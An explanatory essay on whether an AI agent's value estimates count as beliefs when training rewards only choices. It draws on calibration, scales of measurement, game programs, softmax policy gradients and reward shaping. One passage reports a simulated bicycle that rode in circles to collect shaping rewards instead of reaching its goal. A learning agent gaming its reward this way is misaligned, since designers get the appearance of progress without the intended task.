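# Can an agent's internal value estimates be read as beliefs when training only rewards good choices?

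## Value estimates, beliefs and two kinds of training

Many AI systems decide what to do using value estimates, which are numbers they compute for states or options. A chess engine scores each move it considers and plays the one with the highest score. A language model can attach a percentage to its own answer and withhold the answer when the percentage is low. People often read such numbers as beliefs, as when a spectator takes an engine's score to mean that White has a 70 percent chance of winning. Whether this reading is justified depends a good deal on how the system was trained, because some training procedures check the number against what happens, while others check only the choice.

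Suppose two chess engines analyse the same position and pick the same move, but one shows +0.8 for White and the other +1.0. They may differ only in their units. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, once reported scores in pawns, but since version 15.1 a score of +1.0 has meant a 50 percent chance of winning against an equal opponent. The change lowered scores "a bit", according to the release note quoted by Duckfest in *Stockfish 15.1 new evaluation*. If both engines use the new unit, they disagree about how often White wins, and enough games would settle it. But if training depended only on the moves chosen, neither score need mean anything outside its own engine, in which case the engines do not disagree.

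The standard vocabulary for such systems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. In the account that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives, an agent interacts with an environment, its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and a reward is a number that measures how good an action is in a given state. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected sum of rewards from there on:

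V_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the expected sum of these discounted rewards when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q.

A value is a probability in the special case where the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, and γ equals 1. V_π(s) is then the chance that an agent following π wins from s. Small changes to these conditions can make the value very different from the probability. With γ at 0.99, a certain win fifty moves away has a value of about 0.61, although the chance of winning is 100 percent.

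### What a belief would require

To treat "70 percent" as a belief, we have to be able to say what it is the probability of, including who the opponent is and how fast the game is played. Otherwise no result could show the number to be wrong. Stockfish's developers, for example, fitted their curve to games the engine played against itself at sixty seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. The number must also be on a probability scale, so that 0.7 means seven in ten and not just more than 0.6, though a score in other units will do if a known formula converts it. It must match outcomes, so White should go on to win about 70 percent of the positions with that score. And the same number must guide different kinds of decision. Someone who thinks a win is 70 percent likely will use that figure to choose a move, answer a draw offer and set the odds for a bet. If an engine's number is only ever used to rank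 moves, the engine's behaviour gives no evidence about the other uses.

These tests overlap with the standards that Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They use four standards to judge whether something inside a language model counts as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

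Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs should help explain why the system succeeds. If a representation is mostly wrong and performance does not suffer, there is little point in calling it a belief. But high accuracy on a test set does not show that a representation tracks truth. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes, small models that read a quantity off a network's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined these probes in earlier work and added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60. The probes had learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth in the original data.

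Coherence means obeying the rules of probability, giving the same answer to a reworded question, and extending to logical combinations of sentences. For a value estimate, the chances of a win, a draw and a loss must add up to one, and the estimate before a roll of the dice must equal the average of the estimates after each possible roll, weighted by the chance of that roll. Language models do not fully meet this standard. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding by Freedman and Toni that the credences (degrees of belief) which models report break basic axioms of probability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence, but modest adjustments usually restored it. Even perfect coherence would not be enough because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a measure that tracks what most Westerners believe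 can pass the same coherence checks as one that tracks what is true.

Uniformity requires that one method of reading the representation work across subjects, for cities as well as for arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, since it concerns how useful the representation is to the people interpreting it. For value estimates, the requirement seems to be more than pragmatic, because an agent that has to compare an opening position with an endgame needs 0.7 to mean the same thing in both, whether or not anyone is interpreting its estimates.

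Finally, use requires that the system rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Researchers test this by altering the representation and observing what changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* with Gemma 3 27B, a language model that could either answer a question or abstain. It abstained less often when they pushed its internal activity in the direction typical of high confidence, and more often when they pushed the other way. This is good causal evidence, but only for one kind of decision.

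The list omits one step that value estimates require, which is establishing what they are about. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a representation of whether a sentence is true, so the sentence supplies the subject matter. A bare score has no sentence attached, so that step has to come first.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested more widely whether the same belief guides different decisions. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with sixteen prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. From part of the responses they inferred one number per case, a supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining responses. This worked well for the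 most capable models. When two responses differed, the predictions put them in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time.

Some of Smolin and Wilder's prompts posed the same problem in three ways. A model was asked to act if the probability exceeded 33 percent, to decide whether to act given that a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. For anyone maximising expected points, the cut-off is one third in every case. The strongest model came closest to the instructed cut-offs, and the wording had little effect on it. Weaker models shifted their cut-off with the wording, and often required a higher probability before betting. Smolin and Wilder allow that risk aversion could justify the higher cut-off for bets. They think the weaker models do have degrees of belief, but do not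 hold them directly as probabilities. By the tests above, such a model gets the order roughly right but lacks a fixed scale.

### Checking numbers against outcomes

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, an estimator might give White a 0.8 chance of winning in each of five chess positions and a 0.4 chance in each of five others. If White wins four of the first five games and two of the other five, and loses the rest, the estimator is perfectly calibrated on this small sample.

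Two common measures are the expected calibration error and the Brier score. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts the cases into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Here both gaps are zero, so the error is zero. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better. The four wins at 0.8 contribute 0.04 each and the loss 0.64; the two wins at 0.4 contribute 0.36 each and the three losses 0.16 each. The total is 2.00 over ten cases, so the Brier score is 0.20.

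Two other estimators rate the same ten positions. One halves every number. The other gives every position 0.6, because White won six of the ten.

| Estimator | Numbers given | Calibration error | Brier score | Win–loss pairs in the right order (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 71% |
| Halved | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 71% |
| Constant | 0.6 throughout | 0 | 0.24 | 50% |

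Halving the estimates doesn't change their order, so an agent choosing among these positions would make the same choices, even though the numbers are now far from the frequencies. The constant estimator is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the agent choose. Good choices are therefore poor evidence of calibration, and vice versa.

The Brier score also works as a payment. Herrmann and Levinstein describe paying someone 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if an event happens and 1 − x² if it does not, where x is the probability the person announced. If the person really holds probability p, the expected payment is

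p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

Only the last term depends on x, and it costs nothing exactly when x = p. Honest reporting therefore earns the most on average, which makes this a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that the offer would influence a language model, which cannot collect the money and may not care about it. By contrast, training that adjusts a network to reduce the squared error of its forecasts applies the same formula directly to those forecasts, whether or not the network wants anything.

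### Which changes leave a number's meaning intact

Halving the values did not harm choice, but it badly harmed calibration. The psychologist S. S. Stevens treated such changes of scale systematically in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales by asking "in what ways can we transform its values" while the scale still does its job. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the idea using length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so Stevens wanted only statistics that remain valid when we switch between them. *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, by Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, applies his scheme to game programs and includes the absolute scale, which allows no change.

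| Scale | Permitted changes | What carries meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | same or different | players' shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | also ratios of differences | degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | also ratios | length |
| Absolute | none | the number itself | probabilities, counts |

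A belief such as "a 70 percent chance" belongs in the bottom row. Gomboc and colleagues argue that chess evaluations belong in the second row because of how programs use them in minimax search, which looks ahead on the assumption that each side will pick its best move. Each step of the search depends only on which of two positions is better, not on how much better it is. A program could pass the positions themselves up the search tree and compare them directly, without using numbers. They make the same point with the symbols that chess books use to grade positions on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. "Decisive" is three grades above "even" and "slightly better" is one, but it would be nonsense to call the first gap three times the second.

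Gomboc and colleagues concede that, in practice, programs treat differences between scores as meaningful. Programs add up terms for material and king safety, and they skip lines of play whose scores fall short by some margin. But programmers set the margins by trial and error, which the paper says partly makes up for the uneven scale, and it adds that the scale is nearly an interval one within about two pawns of equality anyway. The paper also reports that statisticians, including John Tukey, have objected to Stevens's rules as a code of conduct for data analysis. That objection doesn't affect the use of his scheme here, because a number that could be replaced by any increasing function of itself is not a probability, whether or not one may average ordinal data.

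### Tuning for moves and tuning for results

The scale a number is on depends largely on how the number was produced. In *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, Michael Buro (1995), who wrote the champion Othello program Logistello, distinguishes two ways of setting the weights in an evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. In move adaptation, the programmer tunes the weights so that the program's search picks the same moves as experts as often as possible. In value adaptation, the programmer fits the scores to labelled positions, for instance so that they predict the final result.

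Move adaptation does not fix the scale or the zero point of a program's scores, because multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding any constant to them, leaves every move the same. This is harmless until the program compares positions from different phases of the game. Suppose a program uses separate weights for the midgame and the endgame, both tuned on moves, and scores a midgame position 3 and an endgame position 5. Adding 10 to every midgame score changes no choice between two midgame positions and fits the experts' moves just as well, but the midgame position now scores higher than the endgame position, 13 to 5. Buro concludes that evaluations made this way have for the moment "no global interpretation". In practice, according to Gomboc and colleagues, the team behind the chess machine Deep Thought found that agreeing with grandmasters' moves was "not really the same thing"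 as playing more strongly.

For value adaptation Buro used logistic regression, which models the chance of winning as

P(win | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·β))

where x lists the features of the position and β their weights. The weights came from about 2.5 million positions in some 60,000 games, which early versions of Logistello and another program had played. Add 10 to x·β now and the forecasts go wrong at once, since nearly every position becomes a near-certain win and the recorded results contradict that. The labels tie the number down. And because a win is a win in any phase, scores from different phases become comparable.

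Even so, outcome training does not always give a number exactly the meaning its designer intended. Buro defines the target as the result under perfect play by both sides, but the labels came from fallible programs. He used later searches to correct many of them, solving positions from twenty moves before the end, but the labels still grow less reliable towards the opening. An opening score of 0.7 therefore estimates something between "White wins with perfect play" and "White wins when programs like these play on".

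Buro's distinction applies to learning systems generally. In choice-only training, the value estimates affect the training signal only through the options they lead the system to pick, so a system can choose very well even if its estimates don't match any real frequencies. Prediction training compares the estimates themselves with observed outcomes, so it treats such a mismatch as an error and works to remove it. Comparison training, the usual method for the reward models that score chatbots' answers, requires only that the better of two options get the higher score.

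Many value heads, the network outputs that estimate how well things will go from a given state, belong with prediction training. A common rule for them, temporal-difference learning, runs in Murphy's notation as

V(s) ← V(s) + η[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ the next state and η a small step size. If the current estimate is 0.5, the next state's estimate is 0.9, no reward has arrived, γ is 1 and η is 0.1, the estimate moves to 0.54. Most of these steps pull one estimate towards another, but the rewards are real, and they anchor the chain.

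Some reinforcement learning methods train predictions as well as choices. In actor-critic methods, which Murphy describes as a way to make learning less noisy, the policy learns from how well its actions turn out, while the critic learns to predict those results. The critic's estimate is a candidate for belief in a way that the policy's internal scores are not, even when both are part of the same network.

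## What training on choices leaves undetermined

The backgammon program in Pollack and Blair's *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998) comes close to a pure case of choice-only training. After each roll, a neural network scored the position that each legal move would lead to, and the program played the move with the highest score. Training began with all 3,980 of the network's weights at zero. In each round, the program added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a challenger, which played a few games against the champion. If the challenger won enough of them, the champion's weights moved 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds the champion won 40 percent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program.

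Training never compared a score with a result, so a score of 0.7 need not mean a 70 percent chance of winning, even though the network's output function keeps every score between 0 and 1. Squaring every score throughout training would have changed no move or result, so training could not have corrected the change. Which changes training cannot correct depends on the rule that turns scores into choices.

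### Rules that use only the order

An agent's choices constrain its scores least when it always takes the highest-scoring option in its current state. Applying any strictly increasing function to all the scores in a state preserves their order, so the agent still makes the same choice. Since the agent never compares options across states, each state can have a different function. For example, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 could become 70 and 6 in one state, and −1 and −2 in another.

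Infinitely many evaluation functions produce the same choices, so Utgoff and Clouse (1991), in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning*, reasoned that finding any one of them should be easier than finding the one with the right values. They compared two programs on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. One program learned to predict the remaining distance to the goal, and the other learned only to rank an expert's choice above the alternatives. With three disks, the predicting program needed 1,308 adjustments to its weights and the ranking program needed 5. With five disks, the ranking program solved the puzzle optimally after 11 adjustments, while the predicting program never did, because no setting of its weights could produce the exact distances. Some of this difference comes from the ranking program's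 access to an expert, but its task was also less demanding.

The scores in Pollack and Blair's network are slightly more constrained than the general rule implies, because the network scores positions and a player can often reach the same position from several others. If one choice requires position P to score above Q, and another requires Q to score above R, then P must score above R, even if no choice includes both P and R.

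Minimax search links positions much more tightly. Here the program compares positions at the ends of many different lines of play, so all of them have to share one f. An increasing function passes through both operations of the search unchanged:

max(f(x), f(y)) = f(max(x, y)) and min(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y))

Every value v in the search tree therefore becomes f(v), and the search still chooses the same move. This fails when f differs between positions, as it did when Buro's midgame scores shifted by 10 but his endgame scores did not.

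### Averaging over chance

A backgammon program that plans ahead has to average over dice rolls, and other programs judge a move by averaging the scores from many simulated continuations. Suppose option A leads for certain to a position worth 0.55, and option B leads with equal chance to a position worth 0.9 or one worth 0.1. The program picks A, because B averages 0.5. Cubing the values keeps their order, since 0.1, 0.55 and 0.9 become 0.001, 0.166 and 0.729, but B now averages 0.365, so the program picks B. If an opponent chose between B's two positions instead, the program would pick A both before and after cubing, because B would then count only as its lower value.

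| Who decides B's outcome | A | B | Choice | A after cubing | B after cubing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent (minimax) | 0.55 | 0.1 | A | 0.166 | 0.001 | A |
| A coin (average) | 0.55 | 0.5 | A | 0.166 | 0.365 | B |

If the original numbers were true chances of winning, the averaging program now lowers its chance of winning by five percentage points each time it faces this choice. Over enough games it will win less often, so even training that rewards only wins will tend to undo the cubing.

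The only changes that are always safe for an averaging agent are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant. They are safe because the average of aX + b is a times the average of X, plus b. To see that nothing else is, take a sure value m and a gamble that pays x with probability p and y otherwise, with the same average as m. The agent was indifferent between them, and it stays indifferent only if

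f(px + (1 − p)y) = p·f(x) + (1 − p)·f(y)

If this holds for all x, y and p, the graph of f is a straight line, so the values are on an interval scale. They still need not be probabilities, since replacing every x with 0.5x + 0.2 turns 0.7 into 0.55 without changing any choice. For the choices to stay the same, the replacement has to apply to everything that enters the average, including the results of finished games if the program mixes those in.

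The proof also assumes that the agent faces gambles of every kind. If B had offered an even chance of 0.3 or 0.1, its average would have been 0.2 before cubing and 0.014 after, and the agent would have chosen A either way. An agent that faces only such lopsided choices can have badly distorted values without losing any reward.

### Search with an exploration bonus

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind many game programs, builds up a tree of continuations by following one line at a time. To decide which line to follow next, it adds a bonus to each move's average value:

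score(a) = Q(a) + c·U(a)

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, U(a) is large for moves that the search has rarely tried, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. Adding the same number to every Q still doesn't affect the search, provided the default value for untried moves shifts by the same amount. Doubling every Q does affect it, in the same way as halving c.

Suppose two moves have averages of 0.6 and 0.5 and bonuses of 0.05 and 0.12. The search follows the move with the higher total of average and bonus, which is the first, by 0.65 to 0.62. If we halve the averages but keep the bonuses, it follows the second, by 0.37 to 0.35. The smaller the values are relative to the bonuses, the more widely the search spreads its effort.

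If c stays fixed during training, the scale of the values affects how well the program plays, and choice-only training can push the values towards whatever scale makes the search most efficient. That scale need not be the one on which 0.7 means seven wins in ten. Doubling c, for example, should lead training to favour values twice as large. Some programs rescale the values in the tree to run from 0 to 1 before adding the bonus, in which case choice-only training again leaves the original scale undetermined.

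### Softmax scores and what their gaps mean

Many learning agents choose at random, with better odds for higher scores. The usual formula is the softmax rule,

π(a|s) = e^θ(s,a) / Σ_b e^θ(s,b)

where θ(s,a) is the score of action a in state s. Adding a constant k to every score in a state multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by e^k, which cancels. Each state therefore has a free offset. Nothing else is free, because

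log[π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = θ(s,a) − θ(s,b)

and the probabilities therefore fix every gap between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73 and 27 percent, and so do scores of 102 and 101.

One might hope that the gap measures how much better one option is than another. When training simply maximises reward, it does not. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, begin with a problem that has only one state, where each training step changes a score by

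η·π(a)·(r(a) − r̄)

Here η is the step size, r(a) the reward for option a and r̄ the average reward under the current policy. With finite scores, softmax gives every option some probability, including the worse ones, so the best option's reward is always above r̄ and its score never stops rising. According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), such a policy becomes optimal only "by sending the parameters to infinity".

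Take two options that win 60 and 50 percent of the time, start their scores equal and use a step size of 0.4. Mei and colleagues' rule produces a gap of about 4.3 after 1,000 steps, 6.7 after 10,000 and 9.0 after 100,000, although the difference in winning chances is 0.1 throughout. For small steps, the gap g after t steps follows

sinh(g) + g = η·Δ·t

where Δ is the difference in reward. Since Δ and t enter only as a product, an option with twice the advantage reaches the same gap in half the time. Someone who finds a gap of 6.7 in a trained network can't tell a large advantage from a long training run.

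With three or more options, the gaps also depend on how often the agent tried each one. Mei and colleagues consider rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, with starting probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 percent. By their formula, the first training step raises the score of the 0.9 option more than four times as much as that of the best option, because the agent picks it five times as often.

### Gaps under a penalty

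The gaps stay finite, and acquire a definite meaning, if training penalises the policy for moving away from some reference policy π₀. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In a single state, training then maximises

E_π[r] − λ·KL(π ‖ π₀), with KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_a π(a)·log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy is

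π*(a) = π₀(a)·e^(r(a)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* turns the objective into λ·log Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest when π equals π*. Taking logarithms for two options gives

log[π*(a)/π*(b)] − log[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] = (r(a) − r(b)) / λ

Training changes the score gap between two options, relative to the reference policy π₀, by the difference in their rewards divided by the penalty weight λ. An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, is the special case where π₀ gives all options equal probability. With this bonus, if two options win 60 and 50 percent of the time, a λ of 0.1 gives a gap of 1 and choice probabilities of 73 and 27 percent. A λ of 0.05 gives a gap of 2 and probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. Anyone who knows λ can multiply the gap by it to recover the difference of ten percentage points in win rate.

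This works only if training gets close to the optimum, and some results suggest that it can. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a separate score for every state and action, the shortfall shrinks exponentially with an entropy bonus but only at a rate of 1/t without one. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the exponential rate to some policies over continuous states and actions. Its theorem only requires the policy's features to express the values up to an offset in each state, so a model can learn the best policy even if it cannot represent the offsets.

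In problems with many steps, a "soft" value, which includes the bonus for future randomness, replaces the reward in these formulas. If a position offers two moves worth 0.5 each and the entropy bonus has weight 0.1, its soft value is 0.5 + 0.1·log 2, or about 0.57. With only one such move, it would be 0.5. A gap between two scores can therefore reflect the number of good continuations as well as the chance of winning.

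The form of the penalty matters too. *Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability* (2023) uses a KL penalty with the two policies swapped, which also keeps the scores finite, but the gaps are no longer proportional to the differences in reward. When developers train a chatbot with a KL penalty, the reward is often a score from a reward model. The gaps then recover differences between the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt, which may be weak evidence of whether an answer is correct.

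### Reward shaping

The free offset in each state has a well-known use in reward shaping, where designers add extra rewards to guide the learner, as they often do when rewards are rare. Shaping can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses one point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If the designer adds three points for each step in the right direction, riding in circles earns more points than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998, when the bicycle they were training circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

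Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards safely. The designer assigns a potential Φ(s) to each state and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. A step forward then earns a bonus, and the step back returns it. Over a whole run the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

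and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided the last term fades away or the potential is zero at the end. Every action in state s therefore loses the same amount, Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s), and the best action stays best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, no other change is safe in every environment.

The potential can even remove the state values altogether. If Φ(s) is the value of s under the best policy, the shaped value of every state is zero, as the course notes *Reward Shaping* also show. Suppose the best move in one position wins 70 percent of the time and another move wins 60 percent, while in a nearly lost position the figures are 20 and 10 percent. After shaping, the two moves have values of 0 and −0.1 in both positions. The agent can still choose perfectly, but nobody could tell from these values which position was nearly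 lost. Only the differences in value between actions remain, and Dayan and Singh argue that an agent needs nothing else to improve its policy.

Such an offset is hard to detect from outside. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that use Q-learning, a method that updates estimates of Q(s,a) from experience. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, both make identical updates, so their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). They therefore choose each action with the same probability under any rule that depends only on differences between estimates within a state, such as always taking the top option, occasionally trying a random one, or softmax. If rewards are 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with no discounting,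 the unshaped learner's estimates can converge to chances of winning, while the shaped learner's converge to those chances minus Φ(s). Someone who only watched them play could not tell which learner was which.

Both of Wiewiora's learners use prediction training. The shaped learner predicts its own rewards correctly, but those rewards include the designer's additions. One has to know Φ and add it back to read the learner's estimates as chances of winning.

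### What behaviour reveals about rewards

Choice-only training is much like trying to work out what an agent values by watching what it does. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked how much an observer could learn about a reward function from unlimited data of various kinds. The table gives their main results, leaving out rewards for events that cannot happen in the data, since these are always unconstrained.

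| What the observer sees | What stays free in the reward function |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions best |
| Softmax choice probabilities in every state | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average |
| Preferences between gambles over whole runs | Positive rescaling, and shaping with equal potential in all starting states |
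| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | At least positive rescaling; in some environments, any increasing function that keeps zero at zero |
| The same comparisons, with softmax errors | Nothing |

In the top row, for any values assigned to the non-terminal states, some reward function makes both those values correct and the agent's actions the best ones. Someone who watches a perfect player without knowing what it is playing for therefore can't rule out any value it might assign to a particular position.

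Comparisons containing errors reveal more than comparisons without any because, under the softmax model, people make more errors when two options are close in total reward. If they prefer one stretch of behaviour 73 percent of the time, the difference in total reward is 1 in the model's units. A perfect judge would prefer it every time, which would reveal only the order. Comparing a single step with an empty stretch, whose total reward is zero, then fixes the zero point. But these inferences require knowing exactly how the errors arise and seeing each comparison many times. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely behave exactly as such models assume. Observed errors are therefore weaker evidence about the size of a difference than the theorem alone would suggest.

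Rewards that are equivalent in one environment can also stop being equivalent in another. If an action leads with equal chance to either of two states, rewards of 1 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 10 and −9, and no choice in that environment can distinguish them. If the chance of the first outcome rises to 90 percent, the averages become 0.9 and 8.1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If the data can't distinguish between such rewards, they put essentially no constraint on the expected reward wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones.

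### What fills in the free part

A number that training leaves undetermined still has some value in the finished system, and that value has causes. One is the starting point. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, the change to a softmax score is proportional to

d(s)·π(a|s)·A(s,a)

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, and A(s,a) is the advantage of action a, meaning its value minus the average value of the policy's actions there. Advantages weighted by the policy's probabilities add up to zero, so whatever some scores gain, the others lose. If each state has its own separate scores, their average never moves from where it started. An average of zero after a million steps then indicates only that someone set the scores to zero at the beginning.

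Most networks compute all their scores with the same weights, so the scores are not separate. Utgoff and Clouse's ranking program is a small example. It scores a state by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. When it ranks states x and y in the wrong order, it changes the weights in proportion to F(x) − F(y), the difference between their features. One feature always equals 1, so its difference is always zero and training never changes its weight. The weights that do change also affect the scores of states the program never compared. If a feature matters in the same way everywhere, those scores will carry information about distance to the goal, even though training never tested them for that.

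The same sharing can produce errors that choices do not reveal. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a backgammon network that learned by predicting the results of games against itself. Its estimates of the expected result were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, where an ordinary win counts as one point. Master-level play often depends on much smaller differences, yet TD-Gammon consistently found master-level moves. Tesauro attributes this to the fact that the positions a player chooses between are nearly alike, since they all arise from small changes to the same position. The network's estimates for them are therefore off by about the same amount, and the errors cancel when the positions are compared.

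An error shared by all the available moves does not cancel out when a player has to decide whether to accept a double. In backgammon, a player may offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must either accept or forfeit the current stake. Ignoring later doubles and wins that count for more than one stake, accepting is the better choice if the chance of winning exceeds 25 percent, so the decision depends on the size of the estimate. TD-Gammon's developers added a doubling formula after training and fed the program's estimates into it. According to the enthusiast's site *the neural net backgammon programs*, the leading player Kit Woolsey confirmed that the program accepted too many doubles in certain positions because it underestimated the risk of losing a double-value game. TD-Gammon's prediction training at least tended to correct such errors, whereas training like Pollack and Blair's would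 have done nothing to correct an error shared by all the available moves.

### Options and margins that never matter

Even the order of the scores is reliable only where training has tested it. Suppose an agent always takes an option it scores at 0.6 and refuses another. The refused option's score could be 0.59 or −1,000 without changing behaviour, so the agent's choices put only an upper limit on it. Skalse and colleagues find the same asymmetry for states that an optimal agent never enters. The rewards in those states can be almost anything that does not make entering them attractive.

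Softmax agents try every action occasionally, but the expected update to an action's score is proportional to both the action's probability and how often the agent visits the state. If the agent takes an action once in a million visits, the expected update is a million times smaller than the action's advantage alone would make it. In a state the agent never reaches, scores change only through weights shared with other states. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* constructs a long chain of states with a reward only at the far end. For many policies that seldom reach the end, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, even though those policies are far from optimal. A score that has stopped changing may therefore have received very little training.

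The margin between two states' values can be equally uninformative. When Utgoff and Clouse's program ranks two states wrongly, it adjusts the weights until the preferred state is rated better by exactly one unit, though they note that any difference in the right direction would do. If the ranking is already correct, the program changes nothing, whatever the margin. A margin of one in the finished program may therefore reflect the programmers' choice of target rather than how much closer the preferred state is to the goal.

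## When choices do pin down beliefs

An agent that only ranks moves reveals little about its probabilities, but it reveals much more if it has to act on the same event at many different stakes.

Suppose a system can either answer a question or stay silent. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points, and silence earns nothing. If the system has probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if

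p > k / (1 + k)

The cut-off is 0.75 when k is 3 and 0.9 when k is 9. A system that answers at k = 3 but not at k = 9 therefore acts as if p lies between 0.75 and 0.9. Asking again at k = 5, where the cut-off is 0.83, narrows the range, and testing enough values of k can make it arbitrarily narrow.

Training at one fixed k constrains a system's numbers much less. Suppose k = 3, and one system's numbers match frequencies while another gives 0.99 to every case above 0.75 and 0.01 to every other case. Both answer the same questions and earn the same points, so training doesn't favor either. They behave differently only when k changes. At k = 9, the second system still answers questions it has an 80 percent chance of getting right, and loses an average of one point on each.

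Even with many values of k, the number has to match frequencies only if the designer's code compares it with k/(1 + k). A network that also learns the comparison could store p² and compare it with the square of the cut-off. An observer could still recover p by finding the k at which the system falls silent.

### From bets to scoring rules

The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and result, is an average over bets of this kind. The points in each bet are first divided by 1 + k, so that no value of k dominates merely because its stakes are large. If θ is the cut-off k/(1 + k), a wrong answer loses θ points, and staying silent forgoes 1 − θ points if the answer would have been right. A system that announces probability x and acts on it will answer whenever θ is below x.

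Now let θ take every value from 0 to 1 equally often, and double the stakes to get convenient units. If the answer is wrong, the system loses 2θ at every cut-off below x. If the answer is right, it loses 2(1 − θ) at every cut-off above x. The totals are

∫₀ˣ 2θ dθ = x² and ∫ₓ¹ 2(1 − θ) dθ = (1 − x)²

These are the two cases of the Brier score, which is the loss from acting on a forecast, averaged over all cut-offs. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives the same calculation for weather forecasts.

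This also explains why the score rewards honesty. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the system announces 0.6. At cut-offs below 0.6 or above 0.8, it makes the same decision as it would with the true number. At a cut-off θ between 0.6 and 0.8, it stays silent when it should answer and loses 2(0.8 − θ) on average. Adding up these losses from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.04, or (0.8 − 0.6)², which is the penalty for misreporting in the payment scheme that Herrmann and Levinstein describe. If the only cut-off were 0.5, there would be no penalty for announcing 0.6.

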